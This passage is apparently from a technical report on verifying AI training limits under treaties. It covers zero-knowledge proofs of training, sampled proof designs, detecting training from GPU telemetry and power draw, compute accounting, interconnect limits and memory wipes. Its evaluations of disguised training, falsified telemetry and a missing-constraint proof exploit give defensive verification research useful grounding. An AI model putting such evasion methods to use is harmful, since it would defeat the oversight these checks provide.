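A theoretical alternative is to prove that a result is close enough. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which both sides can compute approximately. The verifier always accepts a result within a small distance of the exact answer, and almost always rejects one beyond a larger distance. The gap between the two distances is a problem for long computations because, in the paper's analysis, the number of extra digits an honest prover needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of successive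 layers of arithmetic. Training has very many such layers, and developers commonly use 16-bit numbers for it. The method also measures closeness to the exact mathematical answer, whereas a verifier wants to know what the GPU computed, including its rounding.

### From a thousand parameters to 13 billion

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of proving training without revealing the model or data. The model it used was a logistic regression, a simple classifier, with about 1,000 parameters. According to a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the commitment took about an hour and the proof about ten minutes. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) credits the 2023 paper with identifying which parts of training take the most computation to prove.

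Later systems proved the training of neural networks. Sun and Zhang's zkDL (2023) handled models with tens of millions of parameters by arranging the whole training calculation as one flat structure. Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) made it easier to combine proofs across many training steps. It took 882 seconds to prove one step for a 10.1-million-parameter version of VGG-11, an image classifier.

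| System | What the proof covers | Largest model in the comparison | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues (2023) | Training a logistic regression | About 1,000 parameters | 600 s, plus 3,690 s for the commitment |
| Kaizen (2024) | One full training step | 10.1 million parameters | 882 s, plus 218 s for the commitment |
| VeriLoRA (2025) | One LoRA step | 13 billion parameters | About 250 s |
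| zkLLMPoT (2026) | One evaluation of a finished model | 13 billion parameters | 131 s, added up from separate benchmarks |

VeriLoRA's proving time is for one A100 GPU. Xia, Xu and Wang, the last of whom also worked on VeriLoRA, later measured how this time depends on the length of the text. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving one training step took 45 seconds with 64 tokens and 327 seconds with 2,048. With 7 billion parameters, proving a step took about 5,000 times as long as running it for the shortest text and 11,100 times as long for the longest. At 327 seconds per step, proving a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps would take one GPU about 38 days, although many GPUs could share the work.

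The jump from 10 million to 13 billion parameters overstates how fast progress was. VeriLoRA commits to the frozen weights once, which takes 156 to 554 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, and then reuses the commitment. Every step of pre-training changes all the weights, so a prover using the same method would have to make a new commitment of that size each time and prove a much larger update.

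### Proving a score instead of the training

The name zkLLMPoT stands for a zero-knowledge "proof of training", but Liang and colleagues leave the backward pass and the updates out of the proof. They prove how well a finished model performs:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the model's average loss on a text.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts, too late for the trainer to tune the model to them.
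4. The trainer proves the score without revealing the weights.

Proving takes the same time however long the training took. Liang and colleagues give proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They calculated these times by benchmarking the individual operations with synthetic numbers, at a batch size of one and a length of 512 tokens, and adding up the results for each model's dimensions. They didn't time a complete proof of a real model, and they estimated some of the times from curves fitted to other measurements. Committing to the weights of the smaller models takes another 138 to 206 seconds, once per model.

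Such a proof could support a rule about what a model can do, like a maximum score on dangerous tasks, but a developer could get a low score by training the model to hide its ability. The proof gives no evidence about the data, the amount of computation or where the weights came from, so it can't replace a proof of training in an agreement that limits those things.

### When an enormous overhead is affordable

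Baker and colleagues estimate the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs for training at about 500,000 times. For a training run that cost $100 million, proving everything would cost about $50 trillion. However, a verifier needs proofs of only a random sample if it picks the sample after the prover has committed to its records.

Suppose, for example, that proving one token of inference takes a million times as much computation as generating it, and that the prover sets aside 0.1 percent of its compute for proofs. It can then prove 0.001 / 10^6 of its tokens, or one in a billion. A prover that falsified three billion tokens would still have a 95 percent chance of being caught. A data center that generated 200 million tokens per second, the worst case in Cankaya and colleagues' storage estimate, would produce one proof every five seconds.

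The calculation is too optimistic for long texts. To generate a token, a model uses intermediate results, called keys and values, from every earlier token. Unless something else guarantees those results, the proof has to recompute them too. With 10,000 earlier tokens, the overhead rises about 10,000-fold, and the same budget covers proofs of only one token in 10^13. The data center would then produce a proof about every 14 hours, or 630 a year, which would still give a 96 percent chance of catching a prover that falsified half a percent of its tokens.

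The prover could avoid most of the extra work by committing to the keys and values as it produces them, so that each proof covers only the latest token. But each false record could then hide much more data. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, the keys and values for one token take up about 500 kilobytes, compared with a few bytes for the token itself. A prover that sent false keys and values between monitored machines could hide 500 terabytes of data across a billion tokens.

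For training, proving even a sample of whole steps takes too much compute. In a run of 100,000 steps, 0.1 percent of the compute equals 100 steps' worth. If proving a step takes 10,000 times as much compute as running it, close to the overhead Xia and colleagues measured for LoRA, that is enough for only a hundredth of the proof for a single step. A verifier of training therefore has to sample much smaller pieces, such as individual entries in a matrix.

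### A design that samples inside each step

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues take this approach in their design for large pre-training runs:

1. **Prior commitment.** Before training, the prover publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the initial weights and a detailed specification of one training step. The specification stays secret. Many other systems hide the weights but reveal the model's architecture, as Allen and colleagues point out.
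2. **First proof.** The verifier picks random examples from the committed dataset. The prover runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification.
3. **Network anchors.** Taps, or network cards that sign their reports, hash the data that servers send one another. These hashes tie the prover's commitments to a run that really took place.
4. **Merkle roots at every step.** The chips compute a root for each of six arrays per layer, including the layer's input and output, and link the roots into a chain.
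5. **Random challenge.** After the verifier has signed the end of a section of the chain, it chooses a step, an array and particular entries in that array.
6. **Proof.** The prover loads the stored weights and repeats the chosen calculation on its own GPUs. It then proves that the requested entries match the roots and the network records, and that the specified operations produce them.

The proof covers the GPU's actual floating-point arithmetic. It splits each number into a sign, an exponent and its significant digits, all of which are whole numbers, and checks that they follow the rounding rules. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one multiplication and addition would take about 90 constraints, which are equations that the numbers must satisfy. Checking every entry in the result of one matrix multiplication in a layer of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 5 × 10^13 constraints. The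 researchers would instead check 4,605 random entries out of about 34 million.

With that many samples, a prover that falsified 1 percent of the entries would escape detection with a probability of 10^−20, but the check would find a single falsified entry only about once in 7,300 attempts. A prover could therefore make a targeted change to a few weights, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge having no formal guarantee against deviations this small.

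The same chain of proofs could enforce a compute limit. Each step's proof would add that step's FLOP to a running total and show that the total was still below the limit. If the prover secretly trained on twice the declared data, about half the steps would use undeclared examples, and seven random checks of the inputs would have a 99 percent chance of finding one. Extra steps would also show up as extra exchanges on the network. Checking only the compute limit would cost an estimated $15,000 to $25,000 per run.

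### What the design would cost

The estimates below are for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and a training budget of $100 million.

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Slowdown and other costs during training | 2–10% of the budget |
| Storing the weights from 100 steps | 81 terabytes |
| Proof of one operation | 20 seconds on 1,024 GPUs, about $12 |
| Proof of one layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes, about $60 |
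| Proof of a full step | 7 hours, about $14,000 |
| A mix of 10,610 challenges, mostly for single operations | $326,000 |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months |

The overhead is 2 to 10 percent, rather than a factor of 5 × 10^5, because the design proves only a tiny sample of the computation. Proving all of it would still take far too much compute. Most of the 2 to 10 percent comes from making the run exactly repeatable. Hashing the intermediate results adds an estimated 0.5 to 1.5 percent, and the sampled proofs only 0.33 percent.

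Nobody has built the system. The computing overhead of repeatability was measured in the eight-GPU test described earlier, but the overhead of the proofs has only been calculated. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that each GPU can prove a million constraints per second, which they say may be optimistic.

Their cost for a full step also assumes a slice of only 2,048 tokens. They cite 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for training Llama 3.1 405B, which is about 1.6 × 10^13 tokens by the 6ND formula, or about 160 million tokens for each of the 100,000 steps in their example. Each entry of the weight update sums contributions from all the tokens in a step. A proof of the full update would therefore cost much more than $14,000, unless the verifier also sampled the slices and found a cheap way to check how the prover combined them.

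The storage estimate covers a moving window of the latest 100 steps. Keeping the weights from all 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes, not counting the optimizer's state. The prover could instead regenerate the weights from occasional checkpoints.

### What the design leaves out

The design covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all of their weights on every token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave several important cases to later work:

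- **Mixture-of-experts models.** These send each token to a few specialized parts of the network, and the model decides which ones as it runs. The prover would have to commit to these decisions and prove them too. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies proofs to DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, but only to inference, and describes the computation as still intensive.
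- **Reinforcement learning.** The prover would have to show that the model really generated the answers it trained on, and how each one earned its score. If another model did the scoring, that model's training would need its own proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can score the answers.
- **Training across several data centers.** Different parties may control different parts of the network.
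- **Traffic inside a server.** The network anchors can't see data that GPUs in the same server exchange.

These gaps matter because leading developers already rely heavily on mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning. Even for dense models, nobody has shown a zero-knowledge proof of a complete language model's backward pass in the GPU's own arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to start with a million-parameter model. They call this the riskiest part of their plan, since a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. They also need a reliable way to match the bytes on the network to the arrays in the prover's commitments, because today's communication software has no stable public format for those bytes.

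### Errors in the proof system

A proof guarantees only what its constraints require, and leaving one out can let a prover prove something false. Fixed-point arithmetic offers a simple example. With a scale of 1,000, the numbers 1.5 and 2.345 become 1,500 and 2,345. Their product is 3,517,500, which the prover must divide by 1,000 to return to the original scale. The correct result is 3,517 with a remainder of 500. The constraints should require two things:

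- 3,517,500 = 1,000 × result + remainder
- The remainder is at least 0 and less than 1,000.

If the programmer forgets the second constraint, the prover can report a result of 3,000 and a remainder of 517,500. The false proof passes because the first equation still holds.

Xia and colleagues found a more serious gap in a modified version of zkLLM, a system for proving inference. In their tests, the verifier rejected shortened inputs and corrupted intermediate values. But the code did not tie the weight values to the claim, so a proof still passed after the weights were changed. Under a treaty, the same error would let a prover commit to one model and run another.

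Sampling more steps wouldn't expose such a flaw, because every false proof would pass. The states could publish the checking program and let their own experts attack it before relying on it, but either side might keep a flaw it found for its own use. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would also need new constraints for each type of chip, which could introduce new errors. If the prover kept its records, the verifier could demand new proofs of old steps after someone fixed a flaw.

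## Telling training from other work by telemetry and power draw

Re-execution and zero-knowledge proofs both start from a run the prover has declared. A secret run leaves no transcript to check, but it still draws power in a recognizable pattern, so a verifier might detect training without seeing any code, weights or data. Researchers have done this with about 97 to 98 percent accuracy on single chips and small servers, but the evidence for whole data centers still comes from simulation.

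### Why training has a rhythm

Training repeats the same cycle at every step. It begins with the forward pass, in which the model computes its predictions, and the backward pass. The chips do most of their arithmetic in these two stages, so their power use is high. Two quieter stages follow:

1. **Synchronization.** The chips add up their results, and much of the arithmetic stops while they wait.
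2. **Optimizer update.** The chips change the weights. They spend most of this stage moving data to and from memory, so their power use dips.

Inference needs only the forward pass. Requests also arrive at irregular times, and the serving software keeps adding new requests to the batch and removing finished ones. A busy chatbot's power use therefore rises and falls irregularly.

In a large training run, the chips go through the cycle almost in lockstep, because each step has to wait for the slowest chip. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new kind of power supply, reports that an H100's power draw falls by about 80 percent when the chip pauses to communicate. The power draw of a job on 50,000 H100s might therefore swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes such swings at a Meta data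 center with 83,000 chips and warns that they can endanger the electricity grid.

A program that recognizes this pattern can show what kind of work a chip did, but not which model it trained or on what data. This limit helps the prover, because the measurements reveal far less than a checkpoint would.

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described classifying workloads by telemetry and power draw as ready for use only where the operator cooperates. It also found no published study with false-positive rates for detecting training from power use. Several studies have since tested detectors against uncooperative operators and measured the detectors' false-positive rates.

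### Reading the chip's own counters

NVIDIA's chips report telemetry, a stream of readings about their own state. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) sampled nine of these readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, of which 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They classified the recordings in 30-second windows with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

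The classifier was right about 98.2 percent of the windows. It recognized 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work as training. On each type of chip it had not seen before, it was at least 99 percent accurate.

The researchers then ran five rounds in which they invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to detect them. The first version, trained only on ordinary work, missed some disguises completely. Classifiers trained on examples of a disguise detected it every time. To test performance on unfamiliar disguises, Rahman and Tajdari withheld each of 20 families of disguise in turn from the classifier's training data. Average accuracy was 95.2 percent against evaders who did not know how the classifier worked, and 92.2 percent when the average included evaders who had studied its internals. Against only the evaders who had studied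 its internals, accuracy was 43 to 87 percent.

Those weak results came from single chips. When training used several chips, the classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of it, partly because communication between the chips left additional signs. This is encouraging because frontier training needs thousands of chips, but the largest machines in the study had only eight.

Disguising training is also likely to make it less efficient, because the backward pass uses extra energy. An operator can spread that energy use over time, but can't avoid it without training less.

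The main weakness is that an operator that controls the software reading the counters can invent the readings. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume protected access to the counters, signed reports and monitoring software that the operator can't replace. A cloud company monitoring its customers can meet these conditions fairly easily, because it controls the machines. Two rival states would still face the problem of trusting each other's chips.

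### Measuring a chip from outside

A verifier can avoid that problem by bringing its own sensor. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training. Accuracy hardly changed when they kept only one reading in 256, and much cheaper equipment might therefore be enough.

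Another 680 recordings covered four ways of disguising training. The classifier was fitted to three disguises and tested on the fourth, with each disguise held out in turn. It detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 percent under the hardest. Adding a rule to detect the dip in power during the optimizer update raised the hardest result to at least 98 percent.

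The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. A run that would normally take 30 days would take between 42 and 98 days, giving the verifier more time to find it.

Every training recording in the study contained at least one complete optimizer update, but a five-second recording of a much larger run might not. The study also used only one chip. A data center with 80,000 chips would need many probes, and someone would have to guard them all.

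### Finding the beat in a whole data center

One meter on a building's power supply would be much easier to install and guard. Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied what such a meter could reveal in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). They had no recordings from a real data center, so they simulated its power use with a model of training from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). In this model, the cycle repeats about once a second, and power falls by roughly 30 percent during synchronization, much less than in *EasyRider*.

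The beat of a real run drifts as chips heat up, slow down or wait for a congested network. A standard test for a fixed frequency caught 98 percent of runs with a steady beat, but only 23 percent of those with a moderate drift. Kimpson and colleagues therefore adapted a method that researchers use to follow drifting tones in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves:

1. Software cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
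2. In each piece, it measures how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies, from about 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second.
3. It looks for the best path through the pieces, choosing one frequency in each.
4. If the score of that path is above a threshold, it reports training.

The score is:

V = (1/n) × (sum of the contrasts along the path − number of frequency steps the path moves)

Here n is the number of pieces. The contrast is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chosen frequency's strength to that of the median frequency in the same piece. A real beat keeps a high contrast as it drifts. Random peaks are usually far apart, so a path that jumps between them loses points for every step it moves.

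The method caught at least 96 percent of the undisguised runs, even when the beat drifted a great deal, with a threshold that 1 percent of honest windows exceeded. The meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 32 percent with a one-second average, because each reading then covers about a whole cycle, which cancels out the beat. Existing equipment may be too slow. Ardestani and colleagues report that the power supplies in Meta's racks average their readings over a second and log one only every few seconds.

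The simulation covered eight kinds of disguise at various strengths, 46 settings in all. The method still caught at least 95 percent of runs in 43 of them. The most effective disguise hid 73 percent of the five-minute windows without reducing tokens processed per second. But the model learned less from each token, so the operator needed 93 percent more compute to reach the same result. Another version hid fewer windows and needed 267 percent more compute. Kimpson and colleagues measured these increases on a language model with only 30 million parameters, and the increase for a frontier model could be quite different.

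Honest operators may also have good reasons to smooth out the beat. Meta did so to protect the grid, using software that removed the training pulses from a large cluster's power use and slowed training by less than 3 percent. Kimpson and colleagues' method still found the beat in a simulated version of smoothing, but it's unclear how much of it would remain detectable at a cluster like Meta's. If a battery did the smoothing, the verifier could put a meter between the battery and the chips. That wouldn't help against software that evens out the chips' own power use.

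Training the largest models may also produce a slower beat than the simulated one. If a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP took a million steps on 16,384 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, one step would last about 5.8 seconds. The beat would then be about 0.17 cycles per second, which is below the range the method searches. Shorter pauses within each step might still produce a faster beat. The verifier could also extend the search to lower frequencies by using longer pieces.

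### Three false alarms a day

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, a cluster run by an honest operator would set off about 2.9 false alarms a day, or more than 1,000 a year. Only about 6 percent of days would have no false alarms.

False positives are a bigger problem for a classifier that judges every chip separately. At a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent, one chip doing permitted work all day would produce about 88 false flags in 2,880 half-minute windows. Ten thousand such chips would produce about 880,000. A stricter threshold would reduce the number of false flags, but the classifier would miss more training.

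Suppose a verifier watches 100 clusters, and one of them trains in secret all day. At a 96 percent detection rate, that cluster sets off about 276 alarms, and the 99 honest ones set off about 285 in total. About half of the alarms are false, but the true ones all come from one cluster, so the verifier can learn much more by pooling each cluster's results for the day than by investigating each alarm.

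The simplest way to pool the windows is to count alarms. If false alarms are independent, an honest cluster has less than a one in 1,000 chance of setting off ten or more in a day. A secret run that the meter detects in only 27 percent of windows would set off about 78 a day.

Kimpson and colleagues preferred a test that the verifier can stop at any time. For each window, the software calculates p, roughly the share of honest windows that look at least as suspicious. It then multiplies a running total by 1/(2√p). A window with p = 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, while an unremarkable one with p = 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. The verifier raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000. Five windows in a row with p = 0.01 would be enough. If its windows are independent, an honest cluster has at most a one in 1,000 chance of reaching that total, however long the verifier watches.

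In the simulation, this test raised three false alarms in 2,000 days of honest operation. Against the most effective disguise, it caught 44 percent of runs within an hour and 87 percent within a day. Watching for longer would not have caught most of the rest. In some of these runs, the meter detected no more than 2 percent of the windows, or about six a day, which is hard to distinguish from a day with unusually many false detections on an honest cluster.

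Pooling reduces random errors but not persistent ones. A company might run a large batch of inference jobs with a regular cycle, for instance to evaluate a model. Kimpson and colleagues also found that the power controller on an A100 can itself produce a slow oscillation. Either pattern could look suspicious in window after window, so pooling would make a false alarm almost certain. The verifier would have to learn what is normal at each site from periods when it was sure nobody was training.

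### Comparing the chip with its declaration

A detector can also look for any departure from the declared work, rather than for training specifically. Scher and Thiergart proposed this approach, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested it on one H200. The verifier first records the chip's current while the chip does its declared work. A program learns the patterns in those recordings and later flags anything that differs from them. The program needs no examples of training or of attempts to disguise it.

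The test used 23.4 hours of recordings and a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the training windows, even when the training was disguised in any of five ways. It also detected all 188 short training episodes hidden between periods of inference, usually within about three seconds.

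On declared work, the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time. It raised none during the 28 minutes of text generation, but that test was too short to rule out a rate as high as six an hour. A commercial service would also run many models under changing loads, and the verifier would need recordings of every kind of work.

The recordings are the weak point. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97 percent of idle time. The verifier would soon notice that error, but training that gets into the recordings does more damage, because the monitor can learn to accept it and raise no alarm. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and later test the monitor with training that the verifier knows about.

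Similarly, an ordinary classifier that scores well in one study may not do so on a cluster with different legitimate work. One of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers, which had learned from examples of disguised training, mistook all of the prompt reading in Kimpson's recordings for training.

| Study | Signal | Main result | Lowest detection rate against a disguise | Cost of disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
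| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters on one to eight chips | 98.2% accuracy | 43% | – |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current of one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule | 28–69% of training speed |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a data center | At least 96% of undisguised runs caught, with 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute windows; 87% of runs within a day | 93% more compute |
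| Kimpson | Current of one chip | All 188 hidden episodes caught | 99.9% of windows | – |

### Training split into smaller jobs

A developer could also divide a large run into jobs that each stay below the legal limit, perhaps using several cloud companies. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, call this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting bank transfers to avoid reporting rules. They propose adding up each customer's jobs:

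1. For every job, the cloud company compares three figures with thresholds: total computation, computation per second, and the rate at which machines exchange data.
2. It labels the job "training" if all three are above their thresholds, "potentially training" if only some are, and "non-training" if none are.
3. It adds up all of a customer's possible training jobs that ran one after another, as well as those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data.
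4. If the combined computation or speed is too high, it refers the customer for inspection.

Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 FLOP for a single job if the legal limit is 10^26 FLOP. Twelve consecutive jobs of 10^25 FLOP would each be well under the limit but would total 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The method relies on totals because a disguise can add activity to a job but can't remove the computation that training needs. As a result, many large but innocent jobs would count as potential training. Seferis and Fist accept this because they consider an unnecessary inspection better than a missed run. They base their case on reasoning about how a developer could split a run, not on experiments, and they acknowledge that the method would fail if the parts of a split run hardly needed to communicate.

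The scheme also needs cloud companies to know their customers, keep honest records and share them. That could work for a government overseeing its own industry, but a state that owns the data centers could falsify the records.

The electricity grid might provide some independent evidence. According to *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), a training job spread over several sites makes power use rise and fall together at all of them. Grid operators could look for this pattern in their own measurements, at least when the sites synchronize at every step.

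### What to do about an alarm

An alarm means that a trace looked like training, or unlike the declared work. A secret training run could cause one, but so could a permitted job that someone forgot to declare, a software update, or a faulty power controller or meter. The strength of the signal may not distinguish these causes. In Kimpson's test, the monitor gave similar scores to hidden training, openly run training and undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also flagged a run that discarded every update and so never trained a model.

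Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation. The two sides would have to agree on the stages of that investigation in advance, as Cankaya recommends for failed checks in general. It would make sense to begin with those that reveal least about the prover's work:

1. **Check the equipment.** A second meter from a different supplier should show the same pattern.
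2. **Check the schedule.** The prover explains the alarm using job and maintenance records that it committed to before the alarm.
3. **Measure more closely.** The verifier moves from the building's meter to a single row of racks, or puts probes on randomly chosen chips.
4. **Check the declared work.** The prover submits random parts of that period's work for re-execution.
5. **Inspect the site.** If the alarm is still unexplained, inspectors visit and the governments become involved.

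Each stage would need a deadline. If all five took a week, a 30-day training run would be over before the investigation was.

The two sides would also need a rule for alarms that nobody can explain, or a cheat could blame every one on a malfunction. Suppose an honest cluster has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm each day. The chance of three or more in a year is then about 0.6 percent, so three unexplained alarms would justify a closer look. But among 1,000 honest clusters, about six would have three or more by chance, so three alarms would be a poor basis for an accusation.

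Even if the investigation confirmed that the cluster had been training, the verifier would still need to know how large the run was, which is hard to estimate from power readings alone. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) estimates how many operations an A100 could perform without its power use revealing them. In the worst case, the total is 116 percent of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format, because hidden work can use a faster format. With the tightest restrictions considered, including re-execution of the declared work, it falls to about 6 percent.

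## Showing that no undeclared training took place

A verifier can check every step of a declared run and find nothing wrong while the prover trains a second model on other racks. To rule this out, the verifier must show either that the known chips had too little spare capacity for a second run, or that nobody could have used the spare capacity for training.

### Balancing the account

Compute accounting compares the work a cluster could have done with the work the verifier has confirmed:

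unexplained compute = (chips × time × achievable speed) − verified work

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, could perform at most 8.64 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Real workloads fall well short of that because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40 percent of peak, the cluster could perform 3.46 × 10^25 FLOP. If the verifier has confirmed 3.30 × 10^25 FLOP of declared work, about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP is unexplained.

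Whether this much unexplained compute is acceptable depends on the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposed treaties that would ban training runs above 10^24, 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. The unexplained compute is enough to reach the strictest limit, which MIRI proposed, but not the other two. However, a hidden run can stop and resume later from a checkpoint, so unexplained compute adds up across periods. The same amount in every 100-day period would total 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP in a year.

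The result is very sensitive to utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve:

| Assumed utilization | Achievable total (FLOP) | Unexplained (FLOP) | Limits a hidden run could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 3.28 × 10^25 | None | None |
| 40% | 3.46 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 43% | 3.72 × 10^25 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 50% | 4.32 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 10^24 and 10^25 |

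All four figures are realistic. Meta achieved 38 to 43 percent when training its 405-billion-parameter Llama model, according to *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, an August 2026 design brief from the company Lucid Computing. Baker and colleagues consider about 50 percent common for training. They give a range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent for inference and other work, so an account of a chatbot service could be far less precise.

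A cautious verifier would assume high utilization, so that a prover with unusually fast software could not gain hidden capacity. But this penalizes honest provers with slower software. If a company achieves 30 percent utilization and the verifier assumes 40, the company's declared work falls a quarter short of what the verifier expects, which looks like the result of a secret run. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could estimate the best utilization achievable in practice and help the prover reach it.

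Larger clusters need more precise accounts of their compute use. Ruling out an undeclared run of 10^24 FLOP on a cluster of 100,000 chips over the same period would require an error of less than 0.3 percent.

### Work that chips do twice

The verifier could instead estimate the number of operations from power readings, but chips often repeat operations. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and developers may recompute them when storing them would take too much memory. Recomputing the whole forward pass raises the factor of six in the 6ND formula to eight.

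Suppose the power readings suggest that the sample cluster performed 4.4 × 10^25 operations, and that all 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP of its declared work was training. Full recomputation would explain the difference, since 3.3 × 8/6 is 4.4. If the prover recomputed nothing, 1.1 × 10^25 operations would be unexplained, enough for a run above two of the three proposed limits. Baker and colleagues suggest capping or forbidding recomputation, though a ban would make training considerably less efficient. The method is easier to apply to inference, which normally involves no recomputation.

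The verifier also has to make sure the prover doesn't declare the same work twice. Re-execution would confirm both declarations, because both would give the right result. In Cankaya's system, the recorded traffic can tie each pass through a model to particular hardware at a particular time, so one pass could not count as two.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals, such as a model's training compute or the share of compute spent on training, are too coarse to stop covert development. It calls for evidence of individual workloads.

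### Slowing the links between racks

If an agreement licenses a cluster only for inference, the verifier can also take away things that training needs and inference does not, such as fast communication between racks. Racks that train one model together exchange updates at every step, whereas racks that answer users' questions can work separately and send little more than text.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the bandwidth that training and inference would need for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. In training, each group of chips holding a copy of the model would send about 1.3 terabytes per step and receive the same amount. With a step every 10 seconds, that is roughly 270 gigabytes per second in total. For inference, a rack of 72 chips would need only about 1.4 megabytes per second, nearly 200,000 times less.

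A limit of 10 MB/s per rack would therefore leave plenty of room for text. But an update to a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, is a terabyte. Sending it would take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. If the calculations for one step took 10 seconds, sending the update would take 10,000 times as long as computing it.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small prototype with two servers, each containing two A100s. Training sent between 1 and 3 gigabytes per second from one server to the other, while text generation averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation came closest to their proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second, with peaks of around 700 kilobytes per second. Loading a model onto the servers exceeded the limit, so an agreement would need an exception for it. For instance, a server that the verifier trusts could check the weights before passing them on.

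The prototype's monitor is software on the prover's own machines, so a treaty would need limiters on the cables themselves.

Lucid Computing proposes adding a memory limit, so that each group of machines has only enough memory to run a model of the permitted size. Training takes much more memory than inference, so training a model ten times that size would need the memory of 36 to 71 groups. Lucid Computing also proposes adding a router that sends each request to a randomly chosen group, which would make it hard for groups to pass intermediate results to one another.

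Lucid Computing estimates that its design would slow the training of such a model by a factor of at least 350. In its example, an ordinary run of about 10^27 FLOP takes 32,000 chips three months. Slowed 350 times, the same run would need more than 11 million chips to finish in three months, or almost 90 years on the original chips. However, an AI model generated the analysis behind this estimate, and the company had not built the system or tried to attack it when it published the brief. The design also gives weaker protection against training models no larger than today's. Developers would have to move web searches, code execution and other tools off the restricted machines.

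### Wiping the memory

Each step of training builds on weights that earlier steps changed, whereas an inference rack can start every day from the same approved model. An agreement could therefore require the prover to erase each rack regularly and prove that it had done so. The verifier does not have to trust the rack, because the proof works by filling the memory with something else:

1. The verifier sends a random seed.
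2. The machine uses the seed to calculate enough values to fill all of its memory. Each value depends on earlier ones.
3. The verifier asks for the values at randomly chosen locations and allows very little time for each answer.
4. The verifier compares the answers with its own calculations.

A machine that kept a secret checkpoint would have no room for some of the values and would have to recalculate them when asked. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes tests of this method on a machine with H200 chips. Recalculating a missing value would take at least 65,536 hashes, but the processor could calculate only about 40,900 in the millisecond allowed for an answer.

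From these tests, Amodo Design estimates that erasing the working memory of a GB200 compute tray, a newer machine, would take about 43 minutes. Including the disks would raise this to about 24 hours, because the GB200 system in the estimate has 15 terabytes of disk space and filling one terabyte took about 95 minutes in a test. The tested disk had an advertised writing speed of 4,000 megabytes per second, but it slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes. Writing to several disks at once might be faster, but Amodo Design had not yet tested this.

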